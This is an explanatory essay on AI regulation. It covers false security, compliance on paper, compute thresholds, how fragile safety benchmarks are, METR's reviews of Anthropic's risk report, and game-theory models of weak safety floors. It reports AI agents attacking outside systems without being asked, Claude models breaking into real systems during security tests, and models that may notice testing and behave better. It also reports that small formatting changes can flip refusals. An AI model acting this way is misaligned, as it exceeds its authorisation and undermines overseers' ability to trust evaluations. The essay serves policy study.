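# False Security from AI Regulation and the Authoritarian Risk of Global AI Control

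## Two warnings about AI regulation

AI regulation is the set of laws, official standards and formal commitments that governments use to try to limit the harm artificial intelligence may cause. Most disputes about it concern whether a rule slows useful products and which companies bear the burden. People who think the dangers of AI are real and large often raise two other objections. The first is that weak or badly aimed rules reassure everyone but barely reduce the danger. The second is that rules strict enough to work, and broad enough to cover every country, would need an authority so powerful that it might become a lasting tyranny. Anyone who accepts both objections seems to be stuck, because the obvious way to fix weak rules is to strengthen them, which brings back the risk of tyranny.

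Both objections mainly concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these are the newest systems from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few others. Regulators often identify these models by compute, the processing power used to train or run them, because counting operations is easier than measuring abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's 2025 law on frontier developers sets its threshold at 10^26.

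The strictest proposals aim at superintelligence, which here means AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence" in official usage. American documents may therefore use the term for any AI, including ordinary chatbots.

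### How each warning works

The first warning is a chain of four steps:

1. A government passes a rule, or companies sign a pledge, in response to public worry about AI.
2. The rule does little about the danger. It may cover the wrong systems, or companies may adopt the documents and procedures it asks for without changing the risk, which is symbolic compliance.
3. People come to believe that somebody has the risk under control, and they believe it more firmly than the controls justify. This is false security.
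4. Caution falls. Developers check less, voters and journalists turn to other things, and legislators feel that they have already dealt with AI.

That last drop in caution is called complacency. If it goes far enough, the rule backfires and leaves safety lower than it would have been with no rule. Step 2 alone is only wasteful. Steps 3 and 4 cause the harm, and they are hard to observe because they happen largely in people's heads.

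It is easier to find officials offering reassurance about AI regulation than to find out whether anyone was reassured. On its *AI Act* overview page, the European Commission writes that the law and its companion programmes "guarantee safety, fundamental rights and human-centric AI". Yet most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The Commission's statement overstates the protection the law currently provides, but it is not evidence that developers or voters became less cautious after reading it.

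The second warning starts from the opposite kind of rule:

1. States decide that some AI is too dangerous for anyone to build, and they give a global body the means to stop it: inspectors in data centres, records of who owns which chips, penalties for countries that refuse.
2. Those means can serve other purposes. A body that can watch and shut down the world's large computers has leverage over every economy and army that depends on them.
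3. Whoever runs the body, or captures it, uses that leverage for wide political control.
4. The control outlasts its purpose. No rival state stands outside it, and the people inside have lost the means to remove it.

By step 3, power is concentrated in a small group whose control others can no longer check or reverse. The worst outcome is stable totalitarianism, total political control that nothing inside or outside the regime can end.

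This is a paradox because AI-enabled tyranny is one of the dangers that oversight exists to prevent. The AI Act bans social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour or character. With narrow exceptions, it also bans police from using real-time biometric identification in public places. A global regulator able to stop every government from misusing AI in these ways would itself hold much of the power it denied them. The same fear also motivates an argument against halting AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", and the first reason it gives is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, so he also has a commercial interest in whether development continues.

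The paradox isn't a strict contradiction. Authority to halt AI development (stopping power) is different from authority to let a further step go ahead (approval power), and neither automatically gives its holder a powerful AI system to use. How far the second warning still applies depends a good deal on whether institutions can keep the two powers separate from each other and from the use of such a system.

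### A ladder of strictness

The warning about false security best fits weak rules, and the one about authoritarian control fits very strict ones. Neither applies to regulation in general, so it matters how strict a given measure is.

Voluntary commitments are at the bottom. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a recent one, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, an internal team should check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor should check it again, and an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". Trump's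 adviser David Sacks treated it as mission accomplished, in Basu's account, while Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks's reaction roughly fits the first warning's prediction about officials, while Amodei's is roughly what critics of that warning would expect from everyone else.

California's SB 53, a disclosure law, requires large frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents to the state. The main limit of such a law is that a company can comply by accurately describing poor practices. Anthropic supported the state disclosure laws, but the proposals in its *Policy on the AI Exponential* are based on the view that transparency alone is no longer enough.

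Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who audit the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Amodei's plan gives them offices, badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank. But Anthropic adopted this arrangement voluntarily and could withdraw from it.

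Under licensing, a developer or provider needs permission before going ahead. China comes close to this for public chatbots. Under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (2023), a provider whose service could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The measures also require generated content to uphold "core socialist values". The permission system serves both safety and political control, which is the danger in the second warning on the scale of a single country. Western proposals are modelled on aviation regulation. Amodei wants an agency that could block or withdraw an AI model much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft, as The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* explains.

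Some groups have called for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, but none has taken place. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but no major developer paused. Others have since drafted a treaty that would ban building superintelligence.

The rungs of the ladder overlap, because a measure's strictness depends on both what it requires and what happens to a company that ignores it. The White House accord, for example, includes outside audits, a fairly demanding requirement, but nobody can enforce it.

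### The rules in force in late 2026

The EU has the most extensive law, but only part of it is in operation. The AI Act's first bans took effect in February 2025. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and enforcement of most of the rules that applied by then began on 2 August 2026. Days earlier, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the central duties for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment also added a ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

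The delay arose because companies need technical standards to know what compliance involves, and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date. For the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the law closest to frontier AI, the Commission had not yet asked for standards and pointed companies to a code of practice.

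Some critics who want lighter rules also complain about empty reform. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the Act regulates too much, and she calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they allowed more time but left the burdens in place.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI, only a patchwork of state disclosure laws, the voluntary accord and executive action, including export controls on AI models themselves. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes US legislation as largely stalled. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised a bill. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

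China regulates AI through binding administrative measures. It issued rules on generative services in 2023, and since September 2025 it has required providers to label AI-generated content. These rules mostly concern what services show the public, and do much less to address the risk that a developer loses control of a model.

### Amodei's call to slow down

In the autumn of 2026, some of the pressure for stricter rules came from the companies those rules would bind. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models, partly because AI had begun to speed up the building of the next generation of AI. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance faster than anyone's ability to understand the results. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including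 those of the AI platform Hugging Face, without being asked to. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

His plan has three steps: embed evaluators at every frontier company, establish common safety standards and speed limits among companies in democracies, and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Of the possible global agreements, he thinks a ban on narrow uses such as making biological weapons would be the easiest, shared testing before release would be harder, and a speed limit on self-improving AI would be harder still. He wants to limit the speed of development rather than halt it. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that an extra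 year or two would be well spent now.

Rivals agreed within hours. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give evaluators the same access, and that Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, also backed the essay. Such agreement means little until somebody gives something up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that Amodei's company was winning the race he proposed to slow, and asked whether the industry should set its own pace at all.

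In his sequel, published on 30 November, Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Stanton lists the five principles Amodei proposes for legislation. Companies would assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally, and would report serious incidents. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine every frontier model, and the government could block its release, internal use or further training. The law would give evaluators access similar to that of employees. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, perhaps through a waiting period before a much stronger model may work on its successors. The fifth principle would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

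Parts of Amodei's proposal can be read as answers to the two warnings. On false security, he wants federal law to be a floor that states may exceed, and he does not want compliance to shield a company from liability for harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes these passages with approval. On abuse of power, Amodei wants decisions to block a model to follow a defined administrative process, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This safeguard is only one clause about procedure, and it concerns a national government that courts and voters can still restrain.

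Even Anthropic, which asks for regulation, has voluntarily adopted a waiting period of only 14 days. Amodei, its chief executive, proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days of every company, according to a Reuters report that Parekh (2026) relays in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

### What regulation can do and what it usually does

The claim that weak rules usually leave people less safe needs more evidence than the claim that they can. Suppose a rule directly lowers some risk by an amount *d*, and the loss of caution that follows raises it by *c*. The rule backfires only if *c* is greater than *d*. If a rule achieves nothing, any loss of caution makes people less safe, but a mediocre rule can still reduce risk overall despite a fair amount of complacency. A single well-documented case would prove that a rule can backfire, but showing that weak rules usually do would require comparing *c*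 and *d* across many rules, including those that worked and went unreported.

The value of a weak law also depends on the alternative. It may be better than no law but still a loss if it replaced a stronger one, or it may make a stronger one easier to pass. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that safety advocates had backed transparency laws partly to keep options open and prepare for a fast reaction later, which is the reverse of the sequence described in the first warning. The White House accord doesn't settle the question, but so far it has not visibly made Washington complacent. Two months after the signing, Amodei was asking for binding law and Senate Democrats were calling AI a top priority, though a run of alarming incidents may explain this better than the accord does.

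The second warning depends less than the first on what usually happens. If each of its four steps had an even chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a probability of about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. But a 6 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would be a serious objection to any plan, so a defender of this warning can accept that most regulators never become tyrants.

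## Why following the rules may not make an AI system safe

The direct benefit of a rule, the *d* in the comparison above, can be close to zero even when every company obeys it. The rule may not cover the dangerous model. If it does, the required tests may fail to detect the danger, or the company may produce the required documents without changing how it builds the model. Each of these failures needs a different fix, because better tests don't help if the rule doesn't require the dangerous model to be tested.

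### Which models the compute thresholds catch

Compute is easy to count, and a developer can estimate it before training begins. But it looked less reliable as a trigger for frontier rules after *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an essay by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released data on how the company trains Claude. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, according to Kaplan's essay, most Claude models released in 2026, including some that pushed the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, far less than outsiders had assumed. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, notes that another Anthropic co-founder clarified that this figure includes post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to write code, solve problems and behave as an assistant.

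Both the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 count post-training too, so the figure is comparable with their thresholds. The two laws differ in other ways:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | More than 10^25 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| What counts | Everything that builds the model's abilities before release, including pre-training, generating synthetic data and fine-tuning | The original training run, plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes |
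| Ways in for a model below the threshold | The Commission can designate it because of its abilities or reach | None |
| Relief for a model above it | The provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk | Developers with yearly revenue of $500 million or less escape the heavier duties |
| Models that only the developer uses | Largely outside the rules until the provider puts the model on the EU market | Inside the rules, if above the threshold |

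A Claude model trained with, say, 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore covered by the European rules but not the Californian ones. California's SB 53 still applies to Anthropic, because training a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a safety framework and launch reports only for models above the threshold, and it encourages, but doesn't require, companies to report serious incidents involving smaller ones.

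How much this matters today depends on which models "most" includes. In a reply to backslashN, the forum user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement could still be true if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, had used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, California's law covers the strongest models but misses those just behind them. Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, so the gap probably matters little there. It would matter more with a capable developer that published only what the law required. Lowering California's threshold would close the gap until developers learned to reach the same abilities with less compute.

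Regulation can also miss models that are never released. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions "Model 2", an internal Anthropic system that the company has no plans to release. Such a model could avoid most of the European duties because it never reaches the market, and the Californian ones if its training used fewer than 10^26 operations. Europe has the lower threshold and can designate models based on their abilities, while California's law covers models used only inside the company. A law that combined these features would miss much less than either does alone.

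Other measures have the same weakness. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any post-training. Kaplan supports publishing the figures but thinks loss is a poor basis for a limit. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses, around 0.902 to 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, about 0.876, but scored only 137. A limit based on loss could have blocked GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. It might also have pushed companies towards smaller pretrained models with more post-training, which may be less safe.

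Kaplan would rather combine a capability score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. That would tie the rule more closely to the danger, but it would also make the rule depend on tests, which have their own problems.

### Crash tests and benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method of scoring the answers. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that regulators treat safety benchmarks like crash tests for cars, and that the comparison fails.

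If a car protects its dummies in a crash at 100 km/h, an engineer can predict that it will also protect them at 60. That prediction relies on physics as well as the test. A car's energy of motion rises with the square of its speed, so the slower car has to absorb only about 36% as much. Engineers know which variables matter and in which direction each changes the result. Nobody has a comparable theory of language models, so no one can list the variables that determine whether a model refuses a request, or infer from its refusal of one request that it will refuse a milder one. Models also learn shortcuts, which are accidental patterns in the test data that lead to the right answer without the ability the test is meant to measure.

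Stanovsky and colleagues tested how fragile safety scores are using AIR-Bench, a set of 5,694 dangerous requests based on government regulations and company policies. A model scores well by refusing them. The team took 160 test cases from 16 categories, wrote 20 versions of each that differed only in formatting and the wording of the surrounding instructions, and gave them to 11 models. Another AI model graded the 35,200 answers. Changes as small as a switch from lower to upper case could turn a refusal into compliance. Qwen2-7B, for example, gave advice on smuggling cocaine in response to one version but refused another. Most models' safety scores varied by at least 5% between the best and worst versions, and Mixtral 8x7B's varied by as much as 20%.

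These results support a narrower conclusion than the one in the paper. A five-point difference on 160 cases is about eight answers, and the gap between the best and worst of 20 versions can widen but not shrink as researchers add more. The models were also small, with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and far behind the frontier of late 2026. A model that refuses 95% of dangerous requests is still very likely to be harder to misuse than one that refuses 50%. But the experiment does undermine the case for a legal pass mark. If a regulator required a score of 90%, the same model might pass or fail because of punctuation, and a pass would not guarantee the same result with untested wording.

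Crash tests are less reliable than the comparison implies. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers, introduced a test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Engineers could use physics to predict how a car would perform at lower speeds, but the driver's-side results were a poor guide to the passenger side because manufacturers had strengthened the side that the institute tested. AI developers have the same incentive to design for the test, and they can adjust their product to it much more easily.

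Unlike a car in a crash test, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, raised this possibility in March when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Good results on alignment tests, which check whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions, are weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested.

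Stanovsky and colleagues want regulators to stop relying on benchmarks. They would require human involvement in decisions and audits of real results for high-risk uses such as medical diagnosis, and only clear warnings for low-risk uses. This is sensible for hospitals and courts, provided that the human actually reviews the output before approving it. It would help less with frontier AI, where the accident people fear could happen on the developer's own computers, before the system has been used on anyone whose outcomes could be audited.

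### What METR could not rule out

Frontier companies combine tests, monitoring records and arguments into a broader case that the overall risk is acceptable, rather than relying on a single benchmark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, makes such a case about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues that Claude models probably have no strong hidden abilities, that undetected severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and security would probably limit the damage if it did exist. Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm as of July was low. In February it had called the risk "very low", as The Next Web noted.

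Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

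When reviewers agree that a model is safe because it is too weak to do great harm, their agreement is little evidence that a stronger successor with the same safeguards would be safe. A headline saying that METR agreed with Anthropic would have been accurate, but would have misled anyone who read it as an endorsement of Anthropic's methods.

The terms of the review also limit how far readers can rely on it. Jurkovic and colleagues describe their work as "relatively lightweight", and they relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers kept their conclusions.

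METR had far more access for its next review, which covered the automation of AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That worry is legitimate, especially for anyone who wants AI development to slow down, but the public cannot easily check the evidence and must decide whether to trust METR's judgement.

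In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, says she thinks the discussion of "verifying" safety claims has started too early. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute. She wants outside investigators to concentrate on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as they can, so that other scientists can judge the evaluator as well as the company. If she is right, a law that simply requires an independent safety audit would leave each auditor to decide what that means, because nobody has agreed on it yet. The companies would also choose the auditors unless the law prevented it.

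### Compliance on paper

Symbolic compliance is older than AI. In *Working Law* (2016), the sociologist Lauren Edelman described how American employers responded to civil rights laws that banned discrimination but left it unclear what employers had to do. Employers created visible structures, such as equal-opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread as good practice. Judges gradually came to accept the existence of these structures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to define what obeying the law meant.

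SB 53 leaves some room for the same process because each large developer writes the safety framework it must follow. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework" was weaker than its main safety policy and had no binding provisions on the internal use of models. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility. Both could be right. SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework, so developers have a good reason to promise less in the document the state can enforce.

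*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on everyday practice, drawing on 161 studies of people who build AI in companies. It found that practitioners had become more aware of possible harms, and that work on those harms had become more professional and routine. Toolkits, guidelines and documentation had spread, but the people expected to use them often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools often did not fit their products. The review recommends that regulators value "substantive accountability over procedural compliance". It also suggests that companies start building up their capacity when they only expect a law, a benefit that a count of later violations would miss.

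This literature describes work inside companies much better than it shows whether that work made products safer. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. A practitioner can say convincingly that a checklist felt like a formality, but that doesn't show how the product would have turned out without the checklist.

### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

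Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, can be observed more directly because it leaves public evidence. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen job candidates must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

The main number in an audit is the impact ratio, which is the rate at which the tool selects members of one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Under US federal guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool without violating it, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The audit covers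 sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, and it does not test whether the tool picks good workers.

Coverage is also a problem here, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including human judgement. An employer who says that recruiters treat the score as one factor among several may be exempt, and the employer makes that assessment itself.

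For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required postings. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used tools the law covers and others may have decided that their tools fell outside its definition. The title refers to the fact that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart. Job seekers also cannot treat the 18 reports as typical, because an employer with an embarrassing ratio has more reason than others to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

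Auditors had similar trouble with the definitions. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in the audits and concluded that the law defined neither the tools it covered nor what made an auditor independent. Vendors, employers and auditors settled these questions among themselves, much as Edelman's account would predict.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department responsible for enforcement. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. Three quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the right place, which may help explain why there were so few complaints.

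Local Law 144 is often cited as an example of symbolic compliance, but most of the employers in the student survey had not complied even symbolically. The law failed at an earlier stage, because its definition was narrow and its enforcer barely looked for violations. The case is good evidence that a rule can achieve very little, but it does not show that the rule backfired, because neither study nor the Comptroller measured whether hiring became less fair or whether applicants became less cautious because they believed the city was protecting them.

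### When a check informs and when it misleads

Defenders of imperfect checks have a good answer to much of this criticism. A test that cannot prove a system safe may still show that it is dangerous, and developers can find faults just by preparing for an outside check.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides an example. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff noticed a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated filter flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. The commitment to share records had improved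 the search before METR drew any conclusions from them.

Public reporting can reveal failures in safeguards and enforcement. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. The Next Web puts the number of conversations at 133 million. For eleven months, anyone relying only on the company's description of its safeguards would have been mistaken about how they were working. Anthropic disclosed the failure under its own safety policy, so the case doesn't prove that a legal duty would have revealed it, but disclosure laws are meant to produce such admissions. In New York, too, the Comptroller could show how poorly the city was enforcing its law only because the law had created duties that an auditor could count.

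Critics of safety tests are mostly talking about passes, while defenders are mostly talking about failures. Suppose an inspector thinks a model has an 80% chance of being safe and gives it a weak test, which an unsafe model fails only 10% of the time and a safe model 1% of the time. If the model passes, the probability that it is safe rises from 80% to about 81%. If it fails, the probability drops to about 29%. These numbers are invented, but many real safety tests are probably lopsided in the same way. Such a test can be well worth running because a failure is a serious warning, but it is a terrible basis for a certificate because a pass provides almost no reassurance.

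Passing a safety test is stronger evidence of safety if an unsafe system would probably have failed. An unsafe system is more likely to pass, or appear to, if the developer has trained it on similar tests or can choose which results to publish, or if the system can recognise the test. A reported pass also needs a date and a reason. Otherwise, people may assume it covers the next model, as they easily could with METR's verdict on the July models.

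The legal consequences of each test result also matter. If a pass allows the developer to release a model or protects it from lawsuits, the developer has a strong incentive to aim for a pass, and the rule relies on the test's least reliable result. A rule that requires an investigation after a failure but grants nothing for a pass gets most of the value of a weak test and gives the developer much less to gain from gaming it.

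## How a weak safety rule can make developers do less

A safety rule could leave a product less safe than no rule would, even if every test were accurate and every company obeyed the law. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) prove this for a game, a mathematical model in which each player's best choice depends on what the other will do. If two companies build a product together and the rule binds only one of them, the other may cut its safety work by more than the regulated company adds.

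### Two companies, one product

The players are a developer, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. The developer moves first. The specialist then examines the model, decides how much to add and sells the product, and the two share the revenue. Before the developer moves, a regulator may announce a legal minimum for safety, or safety floor, for one or both companies. Either company can drop out if it expects to lose money, in which case both earn nothing.

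In the full game both companies invest in performance as well as safety, but the mechanism is easier to see with safety alone:

- β₀ is the safety level of the model when the developer hands it over.
- β₁ is the safety level of the finished product. The specialist can add safety but not remove it, so β₁ is at least β₀.
- *r* is the revenue that each unit of final safety brings in.
- δ is the developer's share of that revenue, which leaves 1 − δ for the specialist.
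- *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for the developer and the specialist.
- θ_G is the floor on β₀, and θ_D is the floor on β₁. The letters stand for "generalist" and "domain specialist".

Each company's payoff is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own work:

U_G = δ*r*β₁ − *c*₀β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)*r*β₁ − *c*₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Because of the squares, each further bit of safety costs more than the last.

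Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly. Each extra unit of safety then earns the specialist 0.5. After it has added *x*, more safety costs 2*x* per unit, so it stops at *x* = 0.25, regardless of the level of safety the developer provided. The developer knows this and faces the same trade-off, so it also adds 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

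### A floor the companies already clear

Now the regulator requires the finished product to reach 0.49 and sets no requirement for the developer. The product was already at 0.5, but the rule changes what happens if the developer does less. Without the rule, a developer that added no safety would end up with a product at 0.25, because the specialist would still add only its usual amount. With the rule, the specialist has to bring the product up to 0.49 or leave the market. It stays, because it earns 0.245 and spends 0.2401, which leaves it about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 without doing any safety work, and final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

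In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares this to a food law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but imposes no duties on their suppliers. The suppliers can take less care because the restaurants have to catch the bad meat. Similarly, economists who study accident law have long argued that if several parties can each reduce a harm, any party the law doesn't hold liable will tend to invest too little in reducing it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces this argument to Steven Shavell's work in the 1980s.

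A drop from 0.5 to 0.49 is tiny, but other floors do more damage. The payoffs above give these results:

| Rule | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer keeps | Specialist keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist: 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist: 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Specialist: 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
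| Developer: 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| Specialist: 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer: 0.5, specialist: 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the developer adds nothing, it earns half the floor. This is more than 0.1875 only when the floor is above 0.375, so a very weak rule changes nothing. A floor just above 0.375 does the most harm, reducing the product's safety by almost a quarter. The harm shrinks as the floor rises further and disappears at 0.5.

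### Why both companies can gain from a strict rule

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did with no rule. This seems odd at first, because a rule only removes options. If both companies could earn more by adding 0.5 each, they could presumably have agreed to do so without a rule.

But the specialist moves last. Once the developer has added 0.5, the specialist does best by adding its usual 0.25, which gives it a profit of 0.3125 instead of 0.25. That would leave the developer with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The developer expects this, so it adds only 0.25. Laufer and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player's best individual choice leaves both worse off than cooperation would. Each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only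 half of the revenue that work brings in, so both stop adding safety too early.

The strict rule works as a commitment device, which removes a player's option to break a promise. The specialist can't stop at 0.75, and the developer can't leave most of the work to the specialist. Together, the two companies would pay up to 0.125 to be regulated this way.

A floor of 1 on the specialist alone would also bring safety to 1 in this example. The developer would add just enough safety to keep the specialist in business and would take all the profit. So once the final standard is strict, the developer's own floor mainly affects who pays. If the floor is above 2, even the cheapest way of building the product costs more than the product earns, and nobody builds it.

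Companies could also commit to restraint without a law. In this game they meet only once, so neither can punish a broken promise later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two rival developers that keep adjusting their speed over time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more capable company gets ahead of it, both face a growing chance of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that danger is low, both companies race. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both possible. When the danger is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a situation in which neither company gains by changing course alone), and self-interested companies can hold back without any government.

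This gives some support to the idea that companies could pace themselves, as Amodei has asked them to, but the conditions are demanding. The companies in the model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they might race even when a disaster would do enormous harm to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress until release, because the company can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. They model rivals, whereas Laufer and colleagues model partners in a supply chain, so a law that helps with one problem may do little for the other.

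### When the theorem applies

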